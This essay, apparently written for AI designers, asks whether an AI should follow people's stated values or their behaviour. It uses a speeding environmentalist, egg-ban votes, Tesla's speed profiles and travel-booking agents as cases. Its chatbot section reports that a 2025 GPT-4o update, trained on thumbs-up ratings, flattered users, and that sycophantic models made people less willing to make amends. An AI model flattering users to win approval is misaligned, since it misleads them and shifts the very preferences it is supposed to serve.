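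On this view, the environmentalist answers 60 as a citizen and drives at 75 as a consumer, so an AI that sets a rule for everyone should use her answer of 60.

Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, agrees with much of this but thinks Sagoff has misidentified the conflict. People value consumption as citizens too, because they think a good society lets everyone enjoy it. If the students had considered the other people who would like to ski there, they would have had to weigh one public value against another. Similarly, a driver who says that everyone should do 60 is proposing that nurses, plumbers and parents spend six more minutes on each trip. Her answer is a citizen's judgement only if she has considered their time, and we can't tell whether she has from the box she ticked.

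### How one set of preferences can produce both answers

Many economists see no need for two roles. Kopp, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to Sagoff in 1993 that people have preferences about their own behaviour and society's, just as they do about coffee and tea. For example, a single ranking could lead someone both to speed and to vote for a slower road.

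Suppose 100 drivers make the 30-mile trip, and each values her time at $15 an hour, so that driving fast gains her 75 cents after paying for the extra fuel. Suppose each fast trip also does $1.20 of harm, through exhaust, noise and the risk of crashes, spread equally over the 100 drivers. Each driver bears only 1.2 cents of the harm from her own trip, so driving fast leaves her about 74 cents better off whatever the others do. But if all 100 drive fast, each suffers $1.20 of harm for a gain of 75 cents, and ends up 45 cents worse off than if they had all driven slowly.

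Now suppose the harm is only 36 cents, the harm from 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, an official American estimate from 2023. The figure is only an illustration, because such estimates change a lot from one government to the next and most of the people carbon dioxide harms are not on this motorway. Each driver still gains by driving fast, but now the group gains too, by 39 cents per driver.

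| What happens | Her gain or loss if a fast trip does $1.20 of harm | Her gain or loss if it does $0.36 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| She drives fast, everyone else slowly | +$0.74 | +$0.75 |
| Everyone drives slowly | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone drives fast | −$0.45 | +$0.39 |
| She drives slowly, everyone else fast | −$1.19 | −$0.36 |

In the $1.20 column, a driver with one consistent ranking would speed every day and vote for a limit of 60, so Sagoff's speeding and his support for the police would need no special explanation. In the 36-cent column, she would speed and vote against the limit.

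The AI cannot tell from either measurement which column it is in. If the drivers care only about their own gains, their records show 75 in both columns. The questionnaires are not much better, because a driver might tick 60 either because the harm really is $1.20 or because she overestimates a harm of 36 cents, so someone has to measure the harm itself.

The drivers might all be better off driving slowly even though they haven't agreed to do so. The gain for the whole group is $45 a trip, or about $21,600 a year if each makes 480 trips. Finding 100 strangers, settling the terms and checking everyone's speed could easily cost more, especially as each driver would gain by cheating. An economist might still take the lack of an agreement as a clue that driving slowly wouldn't leave them all better off. Sagoff (1994), in *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics*, took this kind of reasoning to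 the absurd conclusion that if people always make every bargain worth its costs, whatever exists is efficient, even the ruin of the global commons.

Kopp's reply also has a weakness. He says that people break their ethical codes when keeping them requires too great a sacrifice, as he does when he gives less to charity in hard times. That is a sensible account of the environmentalist and her six minutes. But he also says that a character in a George Bernard Shaw play, who would rather hang than put another man's neck in the noose, makes that choice for personal benefit. If that counts as a personal benefit, no possible choice could be evidence against the theory.

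### Whether other people's speeding excuses hers

In the example, a selfish driver has a better excuse for driving fast than the environmentalist does. If a fast trip does $1.20 of harm, then however fast the others drive, slowing down costs her 75 cents and spares the other 99 drivers about $1.19 of harm in total. If she believes in doing the most good, she should slow down even if no one else does.

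Other people's speeding excuses her only if she thinks she owes a fair share of a joint effort but has no duty to make the sacrifice alone. Many thoughtful people hold this view, and many others reject it. An AI can't tell which view she holds from the fact that she ticked 60.

Baum's question is about her own driving, though, so a driver who thought she was obliged to slow down only when others did would have to answer 75 for now. If the environmentalist holds the fair-shares view, she probably answered 60 because she misread the question.

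### Nyborg's two kinds of valuation

Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, found a similar ambiguity in surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. In Nyborg's model, each person has a personal ranking, which reflects her own well-being, and a social ranking, which reflects her view of what is best for society. A member of parliament uses her personal ranking when she buys groceries and her social ranking when she votes on a bill. Nyborg suggests that some people use their social ranking when they answer the surveys.

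Anyone who answers with society in mind also has to guess who else will pay. Suppose a survey asks the environmentalist what she would pay to prevent one fast trip that does a total of $1.20 of harm, spread across 100 drivers. If she thinks only of herself, the answer is 1.2 cents. If she thinks of society and assumes that everyone will pay the same amount, which Nyborg calls shared responsibility, the answer is still 1.2 cents, provided the drivers are all alike. But if she assumes that nobody else will pay, which Nyborg calls sole responsibility, she may offer the full $1.20.

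The difference can be enormous in a large population. Nyborg calculates that a Norwegian who would pay a tenth of a cent a year for her own benefit could offer $4,300 if she took sole responsibility for all 4.3 million Norwegians. In practice she would stop well before giving away all her money, because each further payment would hurt her more.

Nyborg's evidence comes mostly from what people said while answering survey questions. In a 1993 study, Schkade and Payne asked Americans what their households would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of waste-oil ponds. About 41% mentioned that nobody would have to give much if everyone did their part. They offered $33 on average, compared with $99 for the whole sample. One person with little money offered up to $1,000. Nyborg's theory explains this pattern well, but she was interpreting other researchers' interviews, and some of the low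 offers may have come from people who just wanted a reason to pay less.

The confusion can make a social choice AI's estimate wrong by a factor of 100. If all 100 drivers took sole responsibility and the AI added up their answers, it would conclude that preventing $1.20 of harm was worth $120. Counting votes avoids this error because each driver counts once, whatever she had in mind, but it doesn't measure how much each driver cares.

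The same mistake is possible with the environmentalist's answer of 60. With her time at $20 an hour, her answer seemed to imply that she values a tonne of emissions at $660 or more. But suppose she meant that all 100 drivers should slow down, and counted only her own lost time and the carbon dioxide they would all save. She would then be giving up $1.25 to prevent 190 kilograms of emissions, and a value of about $6.60 a tonne would justify her answer. If she also counted the other drivers' lost time, the figure would return to $660.

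*Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (Nyborg, 2000) argues that people use one ranking when they see themselves as consumers and another when they see themselves as citizens. A carmaker could therefore get one answer to a question in a menu of comfort settings and a different answer to the same question in a letter about air quality.

### Counting 100 drivers

Real drivers are not all alike, and the difference between the two measurements can determine the outcome for all of them. Suppose a social choice AI will set one speed for all 100 cars by majority vote.

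| Drivers | Number | Vote if the AI counts behaviour | Vote if it counts statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say fast and drive fast | 40 | Fast | Fast |
| Say slow and drive slow | 30 | Slow | Slow |
| Say slow and drive fast | 30 | Fast | Slow |
| Result | 100 | Fast, 70 to 30 | Slow, 60 to 40 |

The 30 drivers who resemble the environmentalist decide the result, and the AI's designer decides which way they vote.

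For this decision, there is a good reason to prefer the drivers' statements to their records. None of them has ever been able to choose between a fast motorway and a slow one. Their records show what they do when everyone else is free to speed, and a driver who would vote for a limit could have the same record as one who would hate it. Counting her speeding as a vote for everyone to speed would be the same mistake as counting Sagoff as an opponent of speeding laws.

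But some of the 30 may have been describing an ideal they don't want to live under. Slow wins on people's real wishes only if at least 21 of the 30 want the rule. The wrong result would also be expensive. If a fast trip does $1.20 of harm, a fast motorway costs the group $45 a trip more than a slow one. If it does 36 cents of harm, a slow motorway costs the group $39 more than a fast one.

The case for following people's statements is weaker if the AI sets each car's speed separately. Someone who thinks everyone should slow down together would then be the only one driving at 60, with lorries behind her, which she never asked for. Her driving record is a better guide to what she wants in that situation.

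### Voting for hens and buying cheap eggs

Animal welfare offers a real test, because Californians have bought eggs from caged hens and also voted to ban such eggs. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, compared votes on the 2018 ban with shop sales across 18,837 precincts. On average, 62% of voters supported the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. They also mention a similar case from Michigan in 1976, when 64% of voters approved compulsory deposits on drinks containers. Fewer than 15% of the beer containers and 25% of the soft-drink containers people bought then were returnable.

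Vukina and colleagues explain the egg votes without giving anyone two roles. In their model, a shopper buys cage-free eggs if sparing the hens behind one carton is worth more to her than the extra price, which averaged $1.37 a dozen. If she votes for a ban, she accepts the same extra price but changes everyone else's eggs too. Her concern for one carton's hens therefore needs to be worth only

extra price/(1 + number of other people buying caged eggs)

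With a million other buyers, that is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Nearly everyone who cares at all about hens would vote for the ban, but only those who care a lot would buy the more expensive eggs.

The precinct results mostly fit the model. The gap between votes and purchases was larger where the price premium for cage-free eggs was higher. It was smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how many people don't care about hens. But higher prices would put shoppers off cage-free eggs under Sagoff's theory too. A more distinctive prediction of the model is that the gap grows with the number of people the vote affects, and a single statewide ban couldn't test that.

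Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, used real food and real money to test whether people vote to ban products they buy. Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group, which had about five or about fifty members. In the control condition, roughly 80% of the people who had just chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it. So the gap between votes and purchases isn't only because the people who vote for a ban are different from the people who buy caged eggs.

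However, Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the gap was larger in the small groups, the opposite of what the model predicts. Ignorance explained a little of the gap. Even when the labels made it clear which cookies used which eggs, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share who had bought cage-free snacks. That left Lusk with the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote. This is close to Sagoff's view, but Lusk reached it by ruling out other explanations, and one laboratory experiment with cookies can't rule them out for motorways.

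Some people also avoided paying for the ban. Depending on the condition, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought cookies bought nothing once only the more expensive ones were left. *The Supply Chain's Role in Improving Animal Welfare* warns that votes for better treatment may be "cheap talk" if the voters won't support farmers who provide it. That is a little unfair to voters who keep buying eggs at the higher price, but it better describes someone who votes for slow self-driving cars and then turns off the self-driving in hers and drives it herself.

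The gap isn't universal either. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) surveyed over 3,500 people about donating to various causes and supporting government action on them. Most chose a combination of the two. According to Vukina and colleagues, close to 20% would vote for a law but not give their own money. They also cite a Swedish study that found no difference between people's wish to avoid genetically modified food and their willingness to ban it. An AI therefore shouldn't assume that everyone who praises slow driving but speeds wants a rule for all drivers.

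### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

The best-known evidence about cars comes from six online surveys of Americans about crashes, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015). In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for an autonomous car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as one to buy.

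The difference was larger when participants imagined riding with a family member. Their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives.

This looks like the $1.20 column. Someone equally likely to be any of the 11 people in the first survey's crash would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car sacrificed its passenger, and a 10 in 11 chance if it protected the passenger. Everyone could be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each person would be safer still if her own car put her first.

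Participants mostly did not want a law making everyone buy the self-sacrificing car, as they would have if they had been thinking like Sagoff. Average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, including the one where the car saved ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law could therefore lead to more deaths, by delaying cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

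These answers don't fit well with the idea that a moral statement is a vote for a general rule. Many participants seem to have thought that sacrificing the passenger was the right thing for a car to do without wanting to make anyone's car do it. The environmentalist might feel the same about driving at 60.

Nobody in the surveys bought a car, which is an important limitation if they are used as evidence about words and deeds. Participants only stated their purchase intentions, so the conflict was between two of their answers. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that they were measuring opinion at the very start of a public debate. Later work suggests that self-interest has only a limited effect on moral judgement. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues found that people who took the passenger's point of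 view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most of them still chose to save the pedestrian. That experiment tested what people thought was right, so it does not show whether they would now buy the car.

### Asking about a rule

The AI could learn much more from the environmentalist by asking whether she would want her car to keep to 60 if every other car had to, and whether she would want it to if no other car did.

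| If every other car keeps to 60 | If no other car does | What her original answer probably meant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A standard for herself, which she breaks when she speeds |
| Yes | No | A rule for everyone, which she doesn't break by speeding now |
| No | Yes | A duty to make up for what others fail to do |
| No | No | An ideal she admires, or an answer that sounded good |

Only the second row removes the contradiction. The first question includes her own car on purpose, because some drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey wanted speed limiters in certain other people's cars but not in their own.

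Her answers would still commit her to nothing, so a better test would be a real vote on whether all 100 cars should keep to 60 for a month. With only two options and a majority rule, no driver could gain by voting against her real preference. If the drivers knew how much harm a fast trip does, even the selfish ones would vote for the limit if that harm were $1.20 and against it if it were 36 cents.

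A voluntary pledge would reveal less. At $1.20 of harm, a group of 63 or more slow drivers would each be better off than if everyone drove fast, since 63 times 1.2 cents is just over 75 cents. But each of them would do even better by staying out while the others slowed down, so someone who badly wanted the pledge to succeed might still refuse to sign.

If the environmentalist voted for the month at 60, the AI would have good evidence that her questionnaire answer was sincere, at least as a view about what everyone should do. The designers could then leave an override in her car. If she used it on the first Monday, while the other 99 cars kept to 60, she could no longer say that she was only waiting for everyone else to slow down.

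## What the choice means for autonomous cars and software agents

In a self-driving car, the environmentalist does little driving except when she overrides the car. For the rest of the trip she is a passenger, and people don't necessarily want a car to drive the way they would.

### How people want to be driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this on 15 students. The students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route. On a later day, they rode parts of the route again while the computer drove in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot run had recognised their own driving from its quirks.

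Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as distance to the car in front, how early braking began and speed through turns. On average the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and most thought the style they preferred was their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they considered closest to their own driving, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. One student said the car had left more room than the student would have, but the car was replaying that student's own driving.

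The preference for caution was far from universal. Nine of the 15 students preferred another style to their own on at least one of the four tasks. The other six never did, which would be very unlikely if they had been choosing at random. The difference in defensiveness was significant on only two tasks, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn at a traffic light. On another task, the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The overall test treated each student's choices on the four tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

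A larger survey had a similar result. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for aggressive. On a highway, for example, driving more than 5 mph over the limit scored 1. People's own driving averaged 0.48, and the driving they wanted from the car averaged 0.38. Each score covered six questions, so the difference is roughly equal to making one answer one step more cautious.

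The survey compares two sets of statements and includes no observations of how people drove. Among people who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference between the two scores, so some of the others may have wanted a gentle car because they were afraid of it. If so, the AI shouldn't treat a new owner's preference for slow driving as a moral view, because the preference may disappear once she gets used to the car.

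Da Lio and colleagues' test of an electric-car assistant provides better evidence about speed, although its 72 participants also used simulators. They preferred a setting that made trips about 13.5% longer. On the environmentalist's commute, that would mean travelling at about 66 miles per hour, which matches neither her stated ethics nor her behaviour.

These studies are too small and artificial to show what speed she would want as a passenger, but they give a designer good reason not to assume that she wants the speed she drives. How she wants to be driven is a third measurement, separate from her questionnaire answer and her driving record. It may be closer to her questionnaire answer than her driving record is, but a passenger can like a slow car for its comfort and not care about the exhaust.

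### Tesla's speed profiles

Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) suggested that its survey could help companies develop profiles or settings for their cars. Tesla now sells cars with such profiles. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

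Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a "Max Speed Offset", which let drivers set the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced this setting with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to the release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode's killer feature*, Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry.

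Many owners wanted the maximum speed setting back. On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, replied that "Max speed control is an anti pattern". Programmers use the term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He wrote that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy* reproduces the post and takes it to mean that Tesla has no plans to restore the setting. In the terms of Baum's example, Tesla has removed a way of stating a preference and intends to infer the preference from behaviour.

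A driver who lets her car exceed the speed limit by 10% is probably thinking of an open road, and may not want it to do so beside a playground or in heavy rain. Software that learned how she adjusts her speed to such conditions could serve her better than software that applied one percentage everywhere.

Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes how a police officer in Quebec stopped the news site's editor after the new system, set to Standard, took his car to 78 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone. He had switched the system on less than two minutes earlier to show it to two friends. Under the old system he would have allowed 15 over the limit, which would have kept the car to about 65.

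He said he wanted the car to break the speed limit by a moderate amount, and he thinks nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 when the traffic is doing 60. Tesla's software exceeded the limit by nearly twice as much as he wanted. He keeps the car in Standard because he finds Sloth and Chill too slow and Hurry too fast. An AI would be wrong to infer that he likes Standard, because he picked it as the least bad of five options.

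Each profile also combines settings that a driver might want to choose separately. If the environmentalist chose Sloth, the car would drive below the limit, but other aspects of its driving would change too. Her choice wouldn't show whether she wanted to save energy or disliked abrupt lane changes. She also couldn't set the car's speed to 60.

Tesla also keeps changing what the profiles do. Teslarati reports complaints that Standard is too fast, and describes a car in Mad Max driving 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away. A driver who chose Standard in January and again in June may have chosen two different speeds, so her record of settings is hard to interpret unless the software also records how the car drove each time.

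The system learns from other people's driving before she buys it, so her own choices aren't the only behaviour that matters. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document about European approval, says that the company's neural network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Somebody had to decide which driving counted as high quality, and a driver who tries to save fuel might have picked different examples.

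### Speed limits and liability

The law can narrow the choice between the environmentalist's two speeds. If the limit on her motorway is 60 miles per hour, a car that obeys it can't follow her driving record. If the limit is 70, the car could follow her questionnaire, or it could follow her driving record with 5 miles per hour taken off her usual speed. Companies differ over whether to build cars that keep to the limit.

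Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has said that it designs its cars to follow posted speed limits. Its passengers get the same policy regardless of how they drive their own cars. But a policy of obeying the law doesn't guarantee that the cars always will. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that Austin's school district accused Waymo's cars of illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, after which Waymo issued a voluntary software recall.

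Tesla defends a different standard. In September 2026 it released a study saying that cars using its system don't speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic (*Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds*, The Straits Times, 2026). About half of American drivers also think that keeping up with traffic is safer than keeping to the limit. But a car that matches traffic copies the speed of nearby drivers, including those who think they should slow down. As more cars do this, they will increasingly be matching one another.

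Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's system over about 400 kilometres between 20 and 22 July and published its report in September. The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* says that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the tested stretches in 30 km/h zones, and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. It often detected the 30 sign correctly but displayed a limit of 50.

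Three days of driving by a campaigning group can't show how often this happens across Europe, and the group also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians. But the wrong display matters a great deal for measurement. Suppose the environmentalist was in that car in a 30 zone, and she let it do 44 because the screen showed the limit as 50. Software that learned from her failure to intervene could conclude that she was happy to speed, when she thought the car was driving well below the limit.

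A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, told Reuters that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" and must be ready to step in. Electrek's editor accepted this and said he would pay his fine, but argued that if Tesla wants him to answer for the speed, it should let him set it. That seems fair. A driver who can stop the car from speeding has some control, but he is correcting somebody else's decision after the car has begun to carry it out.

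A robotaxi passenger has even less control. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 9 October, records that the American regulator opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 cars and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. The regulator has not yet decided whether the allegation justifies a full investigation, and Infobae gives the deadline as about 21 January 2027.

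An earlier NHTSA investigation into red-light running and wrong-way driving covers nearly 2.9 million supervised Teslas and lists 58 reports, including 14 of crashes or fires. It is much bigger than the taxi petition, but each of those cars was supposed to have a driver who could take over. Infobae, citing Electrek, notes that a driver who turns on the Mad Max profile has chosen it and remains responsible for the car, whereas Tesla's system alone sets the speed of a robotaxi passing a school. Tesla can't justify that speed by saying the system learned it from the passenger.

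Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or slows her by pushing back on the pedal or reducing engine power. She can override it or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. A carmaker could treat the environmentalist's stated speed the same way. The car would default to 60 each time she started it, and she would have to choose a different speed deliberately.

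| Arrangement | What sets the speed | What software could learn about her | Who answers for speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's old offset | The system, up to a margin the driver chose | How far above the limit she will allow | The driver |
| Tesla's profiles | The system, within the profile the driver picked | Which of five packages she prefers, and when she takes over | The driver |
| Tesla robotaxi | The company's system | Little, except whether she rides again | There is no driver |
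| European speed assistance | The driver, with warnings or resistance | How often she overrides it or switches it off | The driver |

Tesla has also made a concession in Europe, where Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that the company renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and promised that its cars would not exceed the speed limit by more than 10%. Keeping that promise depends on the car reading the limit correctly, and Dagens PS notes that tests in Denmark and Belgium found that the cars can have trouble with speed limits and road signs. On a motorway with a limit of 70, a 10% margin would allow 77, so the environmentalist's car could still do either 60 or 75, and no traffic court will rule on who is responsible for the extra 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

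### What automation does to the evidence

When the environmentalist drives, she adjusts her speed hundreds of times on a single commute. In an autonomous car, she may choose a speed setting once and make a few more choices if she takes over. The AI then has much less behaviour to learn from, but some of it may be better evidence of her ethics, because she can pick the setting in her driveway, without the pressure of a lorry behind her or the temptation of an empty road. If she still picks 75, it is harder to call her speeding an impulse, although she may be running late when she picks it.

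Automation also makes driving slowly less of a sacrifice if she can read or sleep in the car. Suppose this cuts what she would pay to arrive earlier from $20 an hour to $10, and that she would still pay $200 to prevent a tonne of emissions. The fast trip now saves her six minutes, worth $1, but it costs an extra 75 cents in fuel and emits extra carbon dioxide that she would pay 38 cents to prevent, so she is 13 cents better off at 60.

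She cares about the climate as much as before, but the best speed for her has changed because her time in the car has become more useful. A car that copied her old driving would choose the wrong speed. So would a car that had inferred her values perfectly from that driving, unless its designers accounted for the more useful time. The change would be much smaller in a supervised Tesla, whose driver has to keep watching the road.

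Her old driving record therefore becomes a poorer guide just when the car starts using it. A new record has a different problem, which is that the car's own choices affect it. Say she doesn't bother to intervene unless the car goes slower than 62 or faster than 77. A car that starts at 75 will get no corrections and infer that 75 suits her, and a car that starts at 65 will infer the same about 65. In both cases, the inference mainly reflects the starting speed the designers chose.

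The designers could fix part of this by varying the car's speed slightly from day to day, with her permission, and seeing when she objects. They would then learn the range she tolerates, and recording that range is more honest than recording one speed as her preference. Within that range, the car could stay close to her questionnaire answer by driving at 62 miles per hour, only two more than she says she should drive, without provoking her to take over.

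Takeovers are better evidence than silence, but they have several possible causes. Many Tesla drivers say speed is a major reason they take over, according to Teslarati. One Australian owner said his main reason was that the car got the speed zone wrong. His takeovers are evidence of a fault in Tesla's software, and would be misleading as evidence of how fast he likes to drive. Fear of a fine is another likely cause, since it kept far more drivers from speeding in Steinbach and colleagues' survey than concern for the environment did. Software that tried to infer people's ethics from where they slow down might mostly detect where police patrol.

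A simple remedy is to ask the driver, right after a takeover, why she took over. The screen could offer three buttons: "wrong speed limit", "too fast" and "too slow". This reintroduces a questionnaire, but a short one about something that has just happened, so she would have little trouble remembering it.

People who stop using the system altogether are the hardest to learn from. Electrek's editor now uses it mainly on highways, where he is comfortable with its speed, and drives the side streets himself. If Tesla looked only at trips on which its software was driving, he would seem fairly satisfied with it.

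### Chatbots and flattery

Chatbots show the risk of learning from small signals of approval. Developers train them partly on ratings, which people give by comparing replies or pressing a thumbs-up button, and this training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update praised users and their ideas so extravagantly that the company withdrew it within days.

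OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with users. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the test results were good.

A rating falls somewhere between a statement and a choice. It expresses the user's opinion, but she gives it moments after reading something that pleased her. She may want honest advice in general and still press thumbs-up when a chatbot tells her that her business plan is brilliant. This need not be hypocrisy, because flattery works best on people who don't notice it. If she thinks the compliment is accurate, she has no reason to mark it down.

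Cheng and colleagues found something similar in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. A company that followed these ratings would give people more of the flattery that made them worse at settling quarrels.

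Suppose the environmentalist asks her assistant whether it is really so bad to drive at 75. A flattering assistant tells her that she already does more for the planet than most people and shouldn't feel guilty. She likes the answer, and next month she ticks 70 on the questionnaire. The AI would then have changed the view it was supposed to measure. Her stated view would be closer to her conduct, but flattery is a bad reason for that change.

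Without ratings, developers would find it hard to tell which replies help people. The remedy is to ask about more than immediate satisfaction. A company could ask a week later whether the advice was good, or ask raters whether a reply was accurate as well as whether they liked it. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment suggests that the wording of the question matters, because people rated different articles highly when asked what they would "ideally" read. The company would still have to decide how to weigh the later answer against the earlier one.

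### Agents that buy, book and reply

Software agents face the same conflict when they act for someone. The environmentalist might tell a travel-booking agent to choose the train for any journey under six hours, although she booked flights for her last eight such journeys. Some assistants already keep both instructions and evidence of past behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on people's past conversations as well as details they had asked it to save. An agent that stores both a person's instructions and her habits also needs a rule for when they conflict.

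The order of events helps show what she wants now. If she took the eight flights and then wrote the instruction, she is probably trying to change, and an agent that cited her history would undermine her. If she wrote the instruction two years ago and has since booked eight flights by hand, she may have changed her mind or forgotten it, and the agent should ask whether it still applies. A system that merged everything into one profile of her tastes would lose the order of events.

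Another sensible division is to let instructions set the goal and let habits fill in the details. Her rule about trains is short and clear, but she would find it much harder to explain how she weighs a later departure against a window seat or a tight connection. Her past bookings are probably a better guide to those preferences. Ellis and Huang's experiment fits this division, since participants' choices predicted their taste for risk better than their own descriptions did. But the line between goals and details isn't always obvious. If she never books a train that leaves before eight, and the only train leaves at seven, the agent has to decide whether to treat her avoidance of early trains as a detail or a goal.

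Unlike a car on a motorway, a software agent can often wait. It can reserve a refundable ticket, leave the shopping in the basket or save an email as a draft until she has looked at it. This keeps her options open, like the dough in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' kitchen example, which could still become either toast or cake. An agent that asked before every purchase would be pointless, so it should save its questions for those that are expensive, hard to undo or directly contrary to something she has said.

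Delegation can also remove the reason for the conflict. The professors whom Schwitzgebel and Rust emailed were poor judges of how reliably they replied to students. An agent that learned from their behaviour would leave some students without an answer, which would be silly, because the professors probably lacked the time or attention to reply and the agent has plenty of both. When an agent does the tedious part, people's past failures to do it are poor evidence that they don't want it done. But a student may feel that a reply the professor never saw doesn't quite meet the professor's standard.

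The environmentalist's train journey is different because the agent can book it, but she must spend the extra hours travelling, just as she bears the six minutes in her car. If the agent follows her instruction too strictly, she may stop using it and book a flight on her phone.

Suppose she keeps using the agent and it books the train ten times. A newer version that learns from her purchases would infer that she likes trains, although the record mostly shows that the older version followed its instructions. The agent should record who made each choice. If she cancelled one of the ten tickets and booked a flight herself, that would be better evidence of her preferences than the nine journeys she let go ahead.
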